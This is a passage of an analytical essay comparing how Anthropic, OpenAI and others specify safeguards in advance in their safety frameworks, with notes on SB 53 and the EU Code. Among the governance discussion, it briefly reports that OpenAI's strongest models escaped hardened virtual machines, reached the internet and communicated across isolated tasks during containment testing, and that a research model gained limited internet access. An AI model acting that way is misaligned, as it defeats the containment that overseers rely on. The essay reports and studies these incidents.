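A framework can also be precise and still be bad. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Transparency measures whether outsiders can understand what the company has committed to and why, and credibility measures whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. A company that promised in exact detail to use a worthless safeguard could score well on transparency and badly on credibility. Alaga and colleagues warn that commitments based on weak evidence can be ineffective or counterproductive,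 and can create a false sense of security. They acknowledge that their rubric doesn't specify which commitments would be desirable.

Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving safeguards for later "may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty", but object that outsiders then can't judge whether a company is prepared until the risk has arrived. They think how much this matters depends on a framework's purpose. Vague and changeable plans may be appropriate if the framework mainly helps a company learn how to manage risk, but regulators and the public need something they can check if they are supposed to hold the company to it. Stelling and colleagues don't say which purpose should come first, though they cite a 2026 post by Karnofsky about Anthropic's new policy for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk.

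## Where the views part, tested on company practice and law

Between September and November 2026, two of the Forum's members reached one of the highest thresholds in their own frameworks. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyberattacks, and Anthropic concluded that AI was on course to double its rate of progress. Anthropic had spent three years making its advance promises about safeguards less specific, and OpenAI had never written down any safeguards for its Critical level. Their experience is probably the best evidence so far on how much a company can decide about safeguards in advance.

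### Naming safeguards before the model exists

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers every version since 2023. The policy used to sort safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

| Version | Date | What changed in the promises about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Listed specific controls for each level |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced many of the controls with standards the safeguards had to meet |
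| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define each level's tests by the time models reached the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Took sophisticated insiders off the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Kept that structure; revised two thresholds and the rules for risk reports |

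According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 makes no such unconditional promise.

The early versions worked better than this retreat suggests. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plan had four layers: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of what gets through, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Seven months later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and the current policy still describes them in similar terms. So a company can name the main safeguards for a model at least several months ahead. But Anthropic was already building these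 safeguards, and the plan described a design but set no standard for how well it had to work.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched the model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That may well be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company had improved its analysis or discovered that it wasn't ready.

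Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls in its first year, all concerning testing. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

Automated AI research was a harder case. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the policy required a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but said that ruling out this level of capability was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

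Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that the science is too young. Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on future tests or safeguards, and that it had found lists of controls "overly rigid". The second is competition, since a company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones.

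The new policy lists Anthropic's plans alongside its recommendations, and the two differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed hackers and the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 on the RAND scale. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty, but a company could do all of this and still not be secure.

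Anthropic now asks for a strong argument instead of setting standards, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Critics such as Stelling and colleagues would add that this leaves outsiders little to check until the risk has arrived. The complaint about rigidity doesn't explain this change very well. It is a good objection to the lists in version 1.0, but version 2.0 had already replaced many of those with standards. I think competition explains most of the change.

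A company can set a measurable target early, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or beat the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and it calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

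### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's April 2025 framework set standards for security and misuse safeguards at its "High" level, but none for "Critical". If a model became Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them. The Forum treats restricting development as a fallback, while OpenAI's framework relied on it entirely at that level.

The model arrived about sixteen months later. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, and said the company was strengthening its monitoring, alignment work and research security. Axios reported the same day that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also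 begun rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The company judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. In the same post, OpenAI set out the safeguards it now required at this level, so it specified them only after the condition in its if-then commitment had been met. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same rating.

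Pausing some training for two weeks falls short of halting further development, though OpenAI had only preliminary evidence in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a later, broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Both sides can cite this case. A company that had specified its Critical safeguards in 2025 could have started building the expensive monitoring sooner, but it might have specified the wrong things. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, when the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. A 2025 framework that required hardened virtual machines would therefore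 have required a safeguard that failed. A standard for the containment to meet would have stayed useful longer, for example that the company's strongest model must fail to escape when given a large computing budget.

Companies could gather better evidence with little effort by publishing what they would require at the next level and later comparing it with what they used. Anthropic's 2024 plan allows one such comparison, which mostly supports naming the safeguards, but OpenAI's 2025 entry for Critical doesn't allow any.

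### When rivals do not follow

The competition argument depends on whether a company measures risk against a fixed baseline or counts only the marginal risk its own model adds. The Forum left that choice open in its June 2025 report on thresholds.

Suppose the tools of 2023 left a 1% yearly chance of some catastrophic attack, and every company promises not to add more than half a percentage point. Five companies then release models in turn, each adding 0.4 points. If each counts only its marginal risk, all five keep their promise and the chance rises to 3%. This is the Forum's "risk creep". With a fixed baseline, the second release would already break the limit, because the total increase would be 0.8 points. But if only the second company uses the fixed baseline, it holds back, the other four release anyway, and the chance still reaches 2.6%. (The numbers are invented.)

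Three developers have written clauses about this problem.

| Company and date | What triggers the clause | What follows | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google's own adoption of its protocols may depend on theirs | Google revised the framework in September 2025 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions | OpenAI applied this framework to Astra in September 2026 while rewriting it |
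| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | It must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead | Still in version 3.4 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | All relevant rivals can make that strong argument | It must match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary | Still in version 3.4 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Still in version 3.4 |

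Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the situation that worries it most, in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. In that case it has promised only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The promises to delay also require clear or strong evidence about what rivals are doing, which Anthropic says it will often lack.

Anthropic added some protection against risk creep. If it thinks the total risk from the industry is high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. These rules make the creep visible but don't limit how far it can go.

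It isn't clear that competition forced Anthropic to give up its old promise. The company feared that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but it acknowledged in February 2026, and again in July, that this had not yet happened. The old policy also included an exception for competition. Under a footnote in versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

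A leading company seems able to slow down alone, at least briefly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that it would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about how close they are, Anthropic's clause about having a clear lead will rarely apply.

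In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that good practice spreads. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This anecdote comes from an interested party, and it conflicts with the reasoning behind version 3.0. Amodei also wants legislation, including a block on training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's first policy contained a similar rule that applied only to Anthropic.

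A six-week delay can't show whether a company could hold out for a year. Testing that would require a case in which one developer kept an expensive safeguard, its rivals did not, and outsiders could see how its position and the total risk changed.

### What outsiders can judge

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and lists the argument's limitations. A critic can dispute any of these claims without access to a standard that Anthropic set beforehand.

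Outside reviewers have done this with some success. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed a small sample of staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

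The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold shows how a number can help outside reviewers. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In its example, effective computing power grows ninefold in a baseline year, so doubling the rate means two ninefold gains in one year, or 81-fold growth. Zinner reports that METR calculated that the private version of the August report implied 1.97 times the baseline rate, which would be about 76-fold growth in this example.

 

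People who saw much of the same evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, thought by early November that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR estimated the current speed-up at about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), so the evidence could hardly settle whether it was above 2. Everybody at least knew what they were disagreeing about, but Anthropic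 has no comparable number for whether its safeguards at this threshold are good enough.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the public can't see enough of the forecasts to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

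Anthropic also has considerable control over when reviews happen. Its policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one at any time. In a full review, the reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish freely. Reviewers had less freedom in an earlier, lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions.

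In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI said that by November it had introduced them and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. This should make OpenAI's decisions more disciplined, but it helps outsiders only if they can read the arguments and know beforehand what an argument has to prove.

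The law could set that missing standard, but so far it mostly leaves that to the companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to specify safeguards in advance. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describe at a high level which safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also say which kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop.

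The company still chooses the tiers, the acceptable level of risk and most of the safeguards. The Code requires safeguards to be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attack, and gives examples such as data filtering and staged access. The EU's AI Office receives the full framework, but the company only has to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The regulator may therefore be able to judge a company even when the public can't.

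California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail but more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds, apply safeguards in response to their assessments, and review whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment or extensive internal use. The law doesn't specify which safeguards to use or how effective they must be, and it doesn't require a separate plan for each threshold, so a company could probably comply by describing only a process.

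However, SB 53 also requires developers to follow what they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules make specific promises more valuable to outsiders, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so California can't necessarily enforce the policy that describes the company's ambitions.

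The EU rule may be the more informative test. If the AI Office accepted an entry like OpenAI's old one for Critical, which promised to halt until the company had chosen its safeguards, the duty to describe safeguards for future tiers would require very little. If it asked for the safeguards themselves, companies would have to describe measures that the Forum has so far let them leave out.
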